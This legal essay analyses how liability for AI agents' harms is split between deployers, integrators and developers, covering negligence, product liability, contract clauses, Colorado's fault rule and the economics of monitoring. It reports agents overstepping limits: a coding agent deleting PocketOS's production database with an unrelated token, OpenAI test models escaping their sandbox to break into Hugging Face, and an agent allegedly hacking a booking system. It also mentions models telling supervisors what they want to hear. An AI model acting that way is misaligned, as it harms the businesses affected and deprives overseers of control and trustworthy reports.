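# Dividing liability between AI deployers and developers when oversight was inadequate

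## Who is the deployer, who is the developer, and what does oversight of an AI agent consist of?

When an AI agent acting for a company wipes a customer's records or pays the wrong account, civil law determines who bears the loss, and often more than one company had a chance to prevent it. The deployer is the company that used the agent, chose its task and gave it access. The developer is the company that built the agent, trained and tested it, and wrote the documentation. Either one may have overseen the agent poorly, and a court or legislature then has to decide how much that should affect what each company owes.

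### The companies behind an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments, with little step-by-step human direction. A system that reads a customer's complaint, issues the refund and writes to the customer is an agent, but a chatbot that drafts a refund letter for a clerk to send is not. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) goes further, defining agents partly by the fact that they pursue their goals "with little to no human oversight".

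The same glossary distinguishes a model, the trained program that turns inputs into outputs, from a system, which combines one or more models with other software so that people can use them. The developer is the company that builds or trains the model or system. The integrator, often a separate company, turns a finished model into a product by adding the interface, the tools the agent can call and its standing instructions. The deployer is the company or person that uses the agent for its own purposes. If a dental practice buys scheduling software that runs on another firm's language model, the practice is the deployer, the software vendor is the integrator and the model's maker is the developer. Bengio and colleagues use "AI developer" more loosely, for anyone who designs, builds or adapts AI, which would include the software vendor. The narrower usage is more useful because integrators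 and model makers control different things.

One company can fill several of these roles. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* concerns an alleged deletion by Claude Code, a coding agent for which Anthropic makes both the model and the product, so there is no separate integrator. A laboratory that has its own agent write its software is both developer and deployer. An agent can also act on the systems of companies that have no role in it, such as cloud hosts, banks and email providers.

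Contracts link the developer, the companies that build products on its model, and the organizations that use those products. A developer can break this chain by withdrawing its model. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models from Cursor, a widely used coding product, after SpaceX bought Cursor's parent company, Anysphere. According to The State of AI, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. A developer therefore has some say over who builds products on its model, but much less over what happens in the offices that use them.

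### The parts of an oversight program

An oversight program is a company's monitoring, staff training and procedures for preventing, detecting and correcting harmful actions by AI agents.

Monitoring means watching what the agent does, while it acts or afterwards. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD 2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, listed the elements of monitoring: live monitoring, alerts for anomalous or unauthorized behavior, logs of actions and outcomes, and a way to interrupt or halt the agent. Training teaches the people who work with the agent what it can do, when to refuse approval and how to stop it. Procedures set what access an agent gets, which actions need human approval, how the company tests a new version, and what happens after something goes wrong.

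Governments have begun to write such lists for all the companies in the chain. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), produced with the agency's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, groups its recommended practices into those for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. In its summary, ASD advises organizations to introduce agents incrementally and keep them to low-risk tasks. Singapore's framework, described in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), covers limits on access, points that require human approval, technical controls and testing, and user training.

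Only the deployer can do some parts of this work. It decides what the agent may access: which passwords are on the machine, whether the agent can reach live customer data or only a test copy, and how much money it can spend. It also decides which actions need approval and who gives it. It can keep backups of its records where the agent cannot reach them, and its own staff have to read alerts, even those that arrive outside working hours. Approval is the easiest of these tasks to do badly, because a person who clicks "yes" two hundred times a day properly reviews very few of those actions. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* reports that the Singapore framework accordingly tells organizations to audit whether their human approvals work and to back them with automated monitoring.

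Only the developer can do some other parts of oversight. It can test the model on thousands of tasks before release and retrain it if it tends to delete things it should leave alone. A deployer can try the product on its own work, but it usually cannot change the model. The developer knows what went wrong in testing, so warnings about those failures have to come from the developer. It can also build in limits that apply to every customer and track incidents across customers. A single firm may see only one lost folder, but a company that receives forty such reports has evidence of a defect. Where there is an integrator, part of this work falls to it, because it can block a command in its own software whatever the model outputs and is likely to receive complaints first.

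Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe much the same split between users and providers. Users may be unable to judge whether an agent has a dangerous defect, or to fix one if they find it. Providers cannot foresee how customers will use the product.

The deployer's share of oversight also depends on the developer's. Gabison and Xian point out that training can give language models tendencies, such as telling supervisors what they want to hear, that make an agent's own reports a poor basis for monitoring it. The amount of supervision needed depends on the task. In their example, an agent that draws up plans for a public library and then orders the building materials needs closer supervision than one that books a holiday.

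### The basic kinds of liability

Gabison and Xian take their legal definitions from the Restatements, summaries of American law that judges often consult but need not follow. The terms are old and apply to grocers and taxi firms as well as to software.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the harm. A grocer who leaves spilled oil on the floor all morning is negligent toward the customer who slips on it. One variety, negligent supervision, concerns people who act for somebody else. Gabison and Xian cite an auction house that failed to control its security guards, who injured customers while throwing them out.

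Strict liability is liability for harm regardless of how much care the defendant took. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, so a demolition company whose explosives crack a neighbor's wall must pay for the damage even if it took every precaution.

Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, liable for the wrongs of someone acting on its behalf. If a taxi driver carelessly hits a pedestrian while carrying a passenger, the pedestrian can sue the taxi company as well as the driver, and the company cannot avoid liability by proving that it trained him well.

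Product liability makes the maker or seller of a defective product liable for the harm the defect causes. A kettle has a manufacturing defect if it came from a batch that left the factory with loose handles. It has a design defect if every kettle of that model tips over when full and a safer shape was affordable. It has a warning defect if the steam vent can scald and the leaflet contains no warning about it. Courts usually treat product liability as strict, meaning that it doesn't require proof of carelessness. But the test for a design defect often depends on whether the maker had a reasonable alternative, which is close to a test of whether the maker was careful.

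In a negligence case, the quality of a company's oversight may be the only issue in dispute, but under strict or vicarious liability the company can owe full damages even if its oversight was excellent. Which rule applies to an AI agent depends partly on whether a court treats the software as a product or a service, which current law has not resolved.

Two further rules govern how several defendants share one loss. Apportionment divides responsibility into percentage shares. Suppose two careless drivers collide and injure a pedestrian, who loses $100,000, and a jury assigns 70 percent of the responsibility to the first driver and 30 percent to the second. If each driver owes only his own share and the first is bankrupt, the pedestrian recovers $30,000. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole award from any liable party, so the pedestrian can recover the full $100,000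 from the second driver, who can try to recover $70,000 from the first but will probably fail. The choice of rule therefore determines who bears the risk that a defendant cannot pay, which matters a good deal when a small deployer and a very large developer are both liable.

The victim can also be partly at fault. Under comparative negligence, a pedestrian with $100,000 in damages who was 20 percent at fault for stepping out without looking recovers $80,000. Some courts award nothing to a victim who was more at fault than the defendant.

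### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to write code, and it kept its data with a cloud provider called Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* the day after the deletion, when he still thought the data might be lost for good. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gave Railway's side after Railway had recovered the data.

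Crane had earlier created an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, so that PocketOS could add and remove web domains on Railway. On the afternoon of Friday, April 24, the agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway storage volume. It searched for a token, found the one for domains in a PocketOS file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a single delete command. The volume held the live production database. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation.

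Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. He also asked the agent for an explanation. It listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, without checking the volume or Railway's documentation. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weaker evidence than that word suggests, because a model's account of its own conduct is also generated text and may not match what produced the action. The standing instruction that the agent quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, the tool programmers use to track versions of their code. Read literally, it did not mention commands to a cloud provider.

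On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He also contacted lawyers. By Monday, April 27, Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

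The two accounts agree on the central facts but differ on two that matter for oversight. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks, so every token gave full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest access available, though he concedes that Railway's setup screens did not make the choice obvious. Crane also says Railway stored backups in the same volume as the data, so one command destroyed both. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable to the customer. He acknowledges that deletions through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while deletions through its programming interface, which the agent used, were immediate. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to both.

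| Company | Role | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deployer | The agent's task and project rules; where it stored its tokens; any backups it kept outside Railway |
| Cursor | Integrator | The product's standing instructions; its blocks on destructive commands; its approval settings |
| Anthropic | Model developer | The training and testing of Claude Opus 4.6; its guidance on the model's limits |
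| Railway | Cloud provider | The powers attached to each token; confirmations and delays before deletion; the storage and recovery of its backups |

The entries for Cursor and Anthropic are the least certain. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when it reported the recovery. The Cursor entry comes mostly from Crane's reading of Cursor's documentation, which advertised guardrails against destructive commands and a "Plan Mode" that limits the agent to read-only work until a person approves. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had Plan Mode switched on. The Anthropic entry lists what a model developer ordinarily controls. Cursor also offers its own model, Composer, and if PocketOS had chosen it, Cursor would have been both integrator and developer.

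The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, lists PocketOS as both the deployer and a harmed party, and Anthropic as the developer. PocketOS could likewise be on either side of a lawsuit. If it sued Cursor or Railway, its own handling of the token could reduce the damages it recovered. If a rental firm sued over the disruption to its Saturday business, PocketOS would be a defendant, facing a customer that had never seen the token or chosen the agent. In either case, several companies would each have controlled some part of what happened, and the court would have to decide whose failure of oversight should count, and for how much.

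## How does current law divide liability between deployer and developer?

Neither US nor European law has a single rule for dividing the cost of an AI agent's mistakes between its deployer and its developer. A person or business that suffers a loss has to rely on the older law of negligence, agency, product liability or contract. Poor oversight is central to a negligence claim but usually matters less in the others, where the type of loss or the wording of a contract may decide the case before anyone examines how well either company supervised the agent.

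### Negligence

A negligence claimant must prove a breach of duty that caused the harm, and developers and deployers owe different duties. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, identifies two main duties for developers, which are to build reliable software and to give users adequate instructions for it. Deployers have no general duty arising from their use of AI. Their duties depend on their relationship with the victim, so a clinic owes its patients care whether or not software reads their scans. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm to others also has a general duty to take reasonable care.

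However, many agents handle money, records and messages, and their mistakes don't physically injure anyone. Negligence law sometimes bars recovery for purely economic loss, meaning money lost without injury or property damage. The car rental firms that lost their bookings when a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database apparently had no contract with Cursor or Anthropic. If they sued either company in negligence, this rule could defeat the claim even if the company had barely tested its product.

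Where a duty exists, whether the defendant breached it depends largely on oversight. For a developer, Herbosch looks at how well the agent performs its intended job, how much testing the developer did, and whether the developer warned deployers about likely errors. A deployer has to choose an agent suited to the task and supervise it diligently. That might mean checking every output, only the notable ones, or the agent's general performance, depending on how much harm an error could cause.

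American courts often weigh precautions with the Learned Hand formula, under which skipping a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a confirmation step before every deletion would cost a deployer $5,000 a year in staff time and remove a 2 percent yearly chance of losing records worth $1 million. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, so skipping the step is negligent. If the records were worth $100,000, the expected loss would be $2,000 a year, and the deployer could reasonably skip the step.

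Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is hard while nobody agrees on what reasonable AI safety practice is. Official guidance, such as the Australian Signals Directorate's list of practices, may help because courts often consult such documents when deciding what a careful company would have done.

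Defendants may reply that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. Herbosch thinks this defense is weak for current systems, since negligence law requires only that the general category of harm be foreseeable. A company that gives a coding agent access to live data can foresee that data might be lost, even if it cannot foresee which command will cause the loss. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a related defense. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and it can still argue that other companies were at fault, so deployers and developers can continue to blame each other.

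Causation is often the hardest element to prove. Even a well-tested and well-supervised agent makes some errors, so the claimant has to show that better oversight would, more likely than not, have prevented this one. If a company had no human reviewer, it can argue that a reviewer would have approved the action anyway. Some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery when the patients cannot prove that a doctor's mistake caused the harm, but Herbosch notes that courts mostly confine this to medical cases.

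Poor record keeping can hurt either side. A claimant without access to the agent's logs may not be able to show what went wrong, while a company that kept no logs will struggle to show that it was careful once other evidence suggests otherwise. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says in Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light.

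When both companies were careless, the deployer's negligence does not usually excuse the developer. Tesla tried a defense based on someone else's negligence after a crash involving one of its semi-autonomous cars. Herbosch counters this defense with the theory of "enabling torts", under which a company can be liable for carelessly making someone else's carelessness possible. The deployer's own claim against the developer is weaker, because the doctrine of assumption of risk can reduce or bar its recovery if it knew the risk and went ahead.

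### Agency law

If a court treated the AI agent like an employee, the deployer would be vicariously liable for the agent's wrongs in the course of its work, and the claimant would not have to prove anything about monitoring or training.

Agency law is hard to apply to AI agents because it concerns relationships between persons. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the Restatement of Agency's definition, which requires the principal to assent to the agent acting on its behalf and the agent to consent to do so. Software cannot consent in the legal sense, so Kolt uses agency law mainly as a guide to the problems that AI agents raise. In one example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. An employee would understand that many unstated limits apply to that instruction, but it is unclear which of them apply to the agent. Kolt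 also doubts that monitoring, the usual remedy, will work well when the agent acts faster than people can follow and for reasons they cannot interpret.

In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, he writes, a company could escape responsibility for bad advice by replacing its human advisers with software. Contract law already comes close to this. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a binding contract for a company even if no employee knew about the transaction. No equally general rule covers harm caused by software.

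So far, tribunals have often reached similar results on other legal grounds. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a passenger that a bereavement discount could be claimed after the flight. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in Schneier). The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, rejected that argument. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation (a careless false statement on which somebody relies) because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

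The sum was only several hundred dollars, and the decision does not bind other courts. The case involved just one company, since the passenger had no reason to find out who had built the chatbot. Still, it shows how a deployer can bear the loss alone. The customer sues the company they dealt with, and that company has to decide whether a claim against its supplier is worth bringing.

*Mobley v. Workday* supports holding the developer liable. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's hiring software and was repeatedly rejected. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed much of the case to proceed on the theory that Workday itself, not its software, was the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring, rejecting candidates, to Workday,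 and the court held that federal discrimination law could apply to the company that performed it. In May 2025 the court let the age claims go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

On this reasoning, a deployer's weak oversight can increase the developer's exposure to liability. An employer that lets software reject applicants without human review has delegated more of the hiring decision. That strengthens the case that the vendor acted as the employer's agent, though the employer stays liable too.

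On May 28, 2026, the regional court in Munich held Google liable for AI summaries that falsely linked publishers to subscription scams. Google was both the developer and the deployer of the summaries, called AI Overviews, which appear above its search results. According to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026), Google did not correct them even after it received a cease-and-desist letter.

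Under German law, an ordinary search engine is liable for what it links to only after someone notifies it of a clear violation. According to Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, the court did not extend this protection to the summaries because they combined sources into statements that appeared in none of the cited pages. The court therefore treated the summaries as Google's own statements. It also rejected the argument that users should check the answers. Google was therefore directly liable, regardless of how good its complaints system was.

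According to Security Management, the ruling is an interim injunction and Google has said it will appeal. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have accepted similar liability under other German laws, and the Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno believes the principle covers any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public. That may be too broad, because the Munich court relied on Google having both introduced the system and controlled its algorithms. A shop that runs its customer service on another company's model has introduced the system but doesn't control its algorithms.

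### Product liability

In the US, a claimant brings a product liability claim against the developer or integrator. According to Herbosch, the claimant must show that the AI agent is a product, that the defendant sold it, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the harm. Courts traditionally expected a product to be a physical object, but Herbosch thinks they will probably accept AI agents as products. The claim is weaker when the developer runs the agent and charges for its output, because that looks more like a service.

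The plaintiff must next show a defect, which an error alone does not prove. Some courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Others ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and whether the product was not reasonably safe without it. The alternative could be a different model, a screen that makes human review easier, or a product without AI.

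Poor oversight by the developer counts here as indirect evidence. Skipping tests does not by itself make a product defective, but the developer's test results, complaint records and internal messages may show that it knew about a dangerous behavior and had an affordable fix. For example, if a coding product deleted databases without asking, and a confirmation screen would have cost little, the claimant can present that screen to the court as an alternative design. Herbosch suggests that courts could instead treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer liable no matter how careful it had been. No court has established that rule.

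Warnings move responsibility to the deployer. A developer that gives adequate warnings may avoid liability for a risk it could not remove. The warning normally goes to whoever uses or supervises the agent, since the developer often cannot reach the people the agent might harm. Herbosch argues that courts should judge a deployer more strictly the better informed it was, approaching strict liability for a professional who used a simple tool and knew its limits. He would demand less of an autonomous car's owner, because the car is too complicated for the owner to make as informed a choice. Developers could try to avoid liability with long lists of warnings that nobody reads, and Herbosch acknowledges that too many warnings make people less attentive.

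US product liability law also excludes purely economic loss, and does so more consistently than negligence law. A claim over a disrupted Saturday at a rental counter would fail on that ground.

The revised EU Product Liability Directive goes further to help victims. It explicitly covers software and AI, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The claimant must still prove damage, a defect and a causal link. But a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if the product broke mandatory safety rules designed to prevent that kind of damage. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by its later updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

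Under the directive, a deployer's poor oversight does not reduce what the developer owes the victim. If a defect and someone else's conduct together caused the damage, the manufacturer is liable to the injured person in full and has to seek a contribution from the other party under national law. However, only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes damage to property used exclusively for business and to data used professionally, so neither PocketOS nor its customers could have used it.

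The EU AI Act assigns oversight duties to both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring or lending. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, which can be the developer or an integrator. It must manage risks, test for accuracy, build in logging, design the system so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after sale. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to trained people with authority to act, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents.

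Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to begin in August 2026 as part of the high-risk rules, but EU institutions reached a political agreement in May to delay the Act, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*. The European Commission had proposed postponing the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Regulators already enforce some other parts of the Act, including duties to disclose certain AI interactions and label AI-generated content.

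The Act provides for fines, not damages, but it could affect private claims. A provider that breaks a mandatory safety rule may face a presumption of defect under the product liability directive, while a careless deployer faces no equivalent presumption. A separate EU proposal would have made causation easier to prove in negligence cases about AI, but the Commission withdrew it.

### Contract and indemnity clauses

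A contract claimant has to prove that an agreement existed, that the other side broke one of its terms, and that this caused a loss, but usually doesn't have to prove carelessness. If PocketOS promised its customers a working booking system, a rental firm could sue over the missing bookings without showing that anyone had supervised the agent badly. Poor oversight matters mainly if the contract required good oversight, for instance through a clause on reasonable security, or if a limit on liability has an exception for gross negligence.

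The deployer will then try to recover its losses from its suppliers, but their standard terms often leave little to recover. Business software contracts commonly disclaim most guarantees, exclude lost profits and cap the vendor's total liability at about a year's fees. They may also contain an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover the other's losses from certain claims. Vendors often indemnify customers against copyright claims, and customers often indemnify vendors against claims arising from the customer's use of the product.

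Suppose a deployer pays a vendor $24,000 a year for an agent, and the agent causes a third company to lose $500,000. A court finds the vendor 60 percent responsible and the deployer 40 percent.

| Contract between vendor and deployer | Vendor finally pays | Deployer finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant clause | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Vendor's liability to deployer capped at one year's fees; victim collects everything from deployer | $24,000 | $476,000 |
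| Deployer indemnifies vendor for all third-party claims | $0 | $500,000 |

The court's finding about fault is the same in every row. A vendor with enough bargaining power can therefore test its product badly and use an indemnity to pass most of the cost to the deployer. If the deployer is bankrupt, the indemnity is worth little and the vendor has to pay its own share to the victim.

The law sets some limits on how vendors and deployers can divide liability by contract. Their contract cannot take away the rights of a victim who never signed it. American courts often refuse to enforce clauses that excuse gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, and many require very clear wording before they make one company indemnify another for the other's own negligence. The EU directive prevents manufacturers from using contracts to exclude or limit their liability to injured people, but it leaves companies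 more freedom to arrange who finally pays.

### Colorado's rule on relative fault

Colorado has gone further for one kind of claim. Its *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed on May 14, 2026, replaced the state's 2024 AI act before that act took effect. The new law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about individuals in areas such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. It can apply to an agent that ranks job applicants, but not to one that deletes a database.

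The new act creates no right to sue. It applies when someone brings a claim under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and it requires the court to divide fault between deployers and developers according to their "relative fault for the violation". It does not specify how to measure relative fault or how much weight to give oversight.

A developer is liable under this section only if the deployer used the technology in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract. If a developer sells a tool for sorting loan applications and the lender uses it to set interest rates, the developer can argue that the lender alone is responsible for the resulting discrimination. The act does not count a company as a developer if it makes a general component, which could include a language model, and someone builds that component into a covered system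 without the company's actual knowledge.

The act voids any contract clause that would shift a company's liability for its own part in the discrimination to the other company. In the lending example, if the vendor had advertised the tool for setting rates, it could not use an indemnity to pass its share to the lender. The one exception is that a developer can keep its indemnity if the deployer used the tool in an unintended way and the developer had supplied the documents the act requires, including known limitations and instructions for monitoring and human review. Both companies can still buy insurance.

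The act declines to create joint and several liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law". *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* (Dupree and Bates, 2026) reads it this way, but Goodwin and Davis Polk describe the act as ruling out such liability, which goes further than the text. The act also sets a start date of January 1, 2027, and doesn't make it conditional on rulemaking. Davis Polk writes that the start date depends on the attorney general finishing the necessary rules, and that public comment on the draft was due to stay open until at least October 26, 2026.

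The act dropped the 2024 law's requirement that deployers run risk management programs. Goodwin still expects the ban on shifting risk to encourage testing and internal controls, since each company will need evidence that another party was at fault. Courts could also use the act's definition of meaningful human review as a standard for human oversight. It requires a trained person who can override the decision, looks at the primary evidence and does not simply defer to the system. Deployers must offer this review, where commercially reasonable, to people who receive an adverse decision. A company whose reviewers approve everything would have trouble meeting the definition. Even a company that meets it could be liable under other laws, because compliance with the act is not a defense under them.

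### Hacking law and the missing intent

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had left their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody at OpenAI directed the intrusion step by step. An employee who knowingly did the same thing would have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute.

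That statute requires proof that the defendant acted knowingly or, for some offenses, intentionally. A model is not a legal person, so it cannot be a defendant. If the people who ran it neither intended the break-in nor knew about it, there may be nobody who meets the requirement. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) found no case on criminal liability for hacking that an AI agent carried out on its own. Victims can also bring civil claims under the statute, but only for conduct it prohibits, so those claims can fail for the same reason.

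Alston & Bird distinguishes deliberate hacking from two harder situations. A person who tells an agent to break into a system is liable in the ordinary way, because the agent is just a tool. If the person instead gives a capable agent a vague goal and it breaks in, a court may have to decide whether the break-in was so predictable that going ahead amounted to knowing participation. Axios describes an Australian user who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Intent is hardest to prove when neither the developer nor the deployer could reasonably have expected what the agent did.

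Evidence of poor oversight can help fill the gap, but only if it is strong. Alston & Bird lists ignored warnings, disabled safety controls, repeated signs of unauthorized behavior and permissions that the company knew were excessive. Such facts may support a finding of willful blindness, which courts treat as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a willfully blind defendant must have believed the fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company that never thought about monitoring its agents is not willfully blind under that test, so under this statute it may be better off than a company whose staff saw the alerts and did nothing. That advantage should shrink after a first incident, because the company can no longer say it had no idea.

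Civil courts may find the necessary knowledge in other evidence, such as an express refusal of access. Amazon sued Perplexity because its AI browser, Comet, kept entering customers' password-protected Amazon accounts after Amazon had withdrawn permission. Although the customers had agreed to the access, a court granted a preliminary injunction. It relied largely on Amazon's refusal and did not require proof that a human had directed each visit. The injunction is on hold while Perplexity appeals.

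Hugging Face could also claim that OpenAI, which both developed and deployed the models, was negligent in containing the test, although the economic loss rule might limit what it could recover. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, which Axios sees as a sign of possible investigations under consumer protection, privacy or computer crime laws.

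### The FTC chairman's position

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, does not need to prove criminal intent. In September 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned AI companies that the human operators of "rogue" AI are responsible for it, not the tools (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, takes this to mean that companies are responsible for their agents under consumer protection law, even where hacking law may not apply.

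This position is clearest for deployers. A developer that runs its own agent is also an operator, but the liability of a developer whose customer misuses a general tool is less certain. In 2024 Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalized Rytr, a company whose writing software could generate fake product reviews. He argued that the agency was stretching its powers by punishing a developer for what other people might do with its product. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC has since cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false claims about them. A developer that advertises safeguards it does not have is therefore an easier target than one that honestly sells a product with few safeguards.

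An FTC case also does not decide how two companies should share a victim's loss, and private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act. They have to rely on state consumer law or the claims above. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees gaps there that are especially serious for AI model developers.

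## Why should better oversight reduce a company's liability?

Current law gives a company credit for good oversight in negligence claims, but little or none in several other kinds of claim. Whether it should give more is partly an economic question. Credit means that a company that harmed someone pays less than it otherwise would, so it is worth giving only if it leads companies to prevent harm they would otherwise have allowed. Legal scholars worked out most of this argument in the 1990s for crimes committed by employees, and it applies to AI agents with some changes.

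### Three things that credit can change

Suppose an AI agent wrongly cancels a customer's orders and the customer loses $300,000. A regulator also fines the deployer $100,000. The deployer then shows that it had monitored the agent well.

Credit for good oversight could relieve the deployer of all liability to the customer. A court that finds the monitoring reasonable will reject a negligence claim, and a statutory safe harbor could have the same effect. The customer then bears the $300,000 loss unless it has a separate claim against the developer, which the deployer's good conduct does not create.

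Credit could instead reduce the fine. If the regulator halves it, the deployer saves $50,000, the government collects $50,000 less, and the developer owes the same amount.

Credit could also change how two liable companies share the customer's loss. Suppose the court would normally split a $300,000 loss equally, but assigns only 30 percent to the deployer because of its monitoring. The deployer pays $90,000 instead of $150,000, and the developer pays $210,000. The customer receives $300,000 either way.

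Costs move between the deployer and the developer only when their shares of liability change. Most of the economic argument for giving companies credit for good oversight, however, concerns penalties. It can justify a smaller fine for a company that monitored well, but that doesn't by itself justify paying the victim less or charging the developer more. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997), the standard statement of the argument, notes that private lawsuits raise a further problem because damages also affect how careful victims are and how many weak claims they bring.

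### How strict liability can discourage monitoring

The usual argument for strict liability is that a company that pays for all the harm it causes will spend money on safety whenever that costs less than the harm it would prevent. Its prices will also reflect the harm, so customers won't buy too much of a dangerous product.

Arlen and Kraakman accept this for what they call preventive measures, which make misconduct harder or less profitable without making the authorities more likely to discover it. Examples are strict controls on cash payments, tight security at a drug warehouse, and pay that doesn't reward short-term profits. The company usually knows better than a court which of these are worth having, so the court can charge it for the harm and let the company choose.

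Policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, are different because they increase the chance that wrongdoing is discovered. A brokerage that records its brokers' phone calls will deter some fraud. But when a broker cheats a client anyway, the recording is evidence against the brokerage. Under strict liability the firm pays for each fraud that comes to light, so recording reduces the number of frauds but increases the proportion it pays for. If the second effect is larger, the firm is better off not recording.

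In Arlen and Kraakman's example, five employees break the law if nobody monitors them, and the authorities detect one violation in five. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the authorities detect half of the violations. The firm can therefore expect to pay one penalty if it doesn't monitor, and one and a half penalties plus the cost of monitoring if it does. Raising the penalty widens this gap, which makes monitoring even less attractive.

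They add that the firm's warning may not be credible. Employees often cannot tell whether anyone listens to the recordings. If they believe the warning, it has already had its effect, and the firm can save money by not listening. Employees can work this out, so they may ignore the warning. A rule that penalizes the firm for failing to monitor gives it a separate reason to do what it announced.

Prosecutors also have reason to want companies to monitor. In *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen told Corporate Crime Reporter that deterring corporate crime requires significant sanctions on individuals, and that those sanctions often depend on evidence from the firm.

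An oversight program for AI agents includes both preventive and policing measures. Keeping an agent away from live customer data and requiring confirmation before it deletes anything are preventive, and strict liability already gives a deployer good reason to do both. Logs, alerts and incident reports are policing measures, because they leave evidence that a claimant or regulator can use. The case for reducing a company's liability is strongest for policing measures.

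The credibility argument is weaker for AI agents. Monitoring an agent reduces harm mainly when someone stops an action in time or corrects the agent afterwards, and a deployer gets neither benefit if it warns that it will monitor but doesn't. The argument still applies to the employees who supervise the agent, because they may approve its actions carelessly if they think nobody reviews their approvals.

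### What the numbers look like

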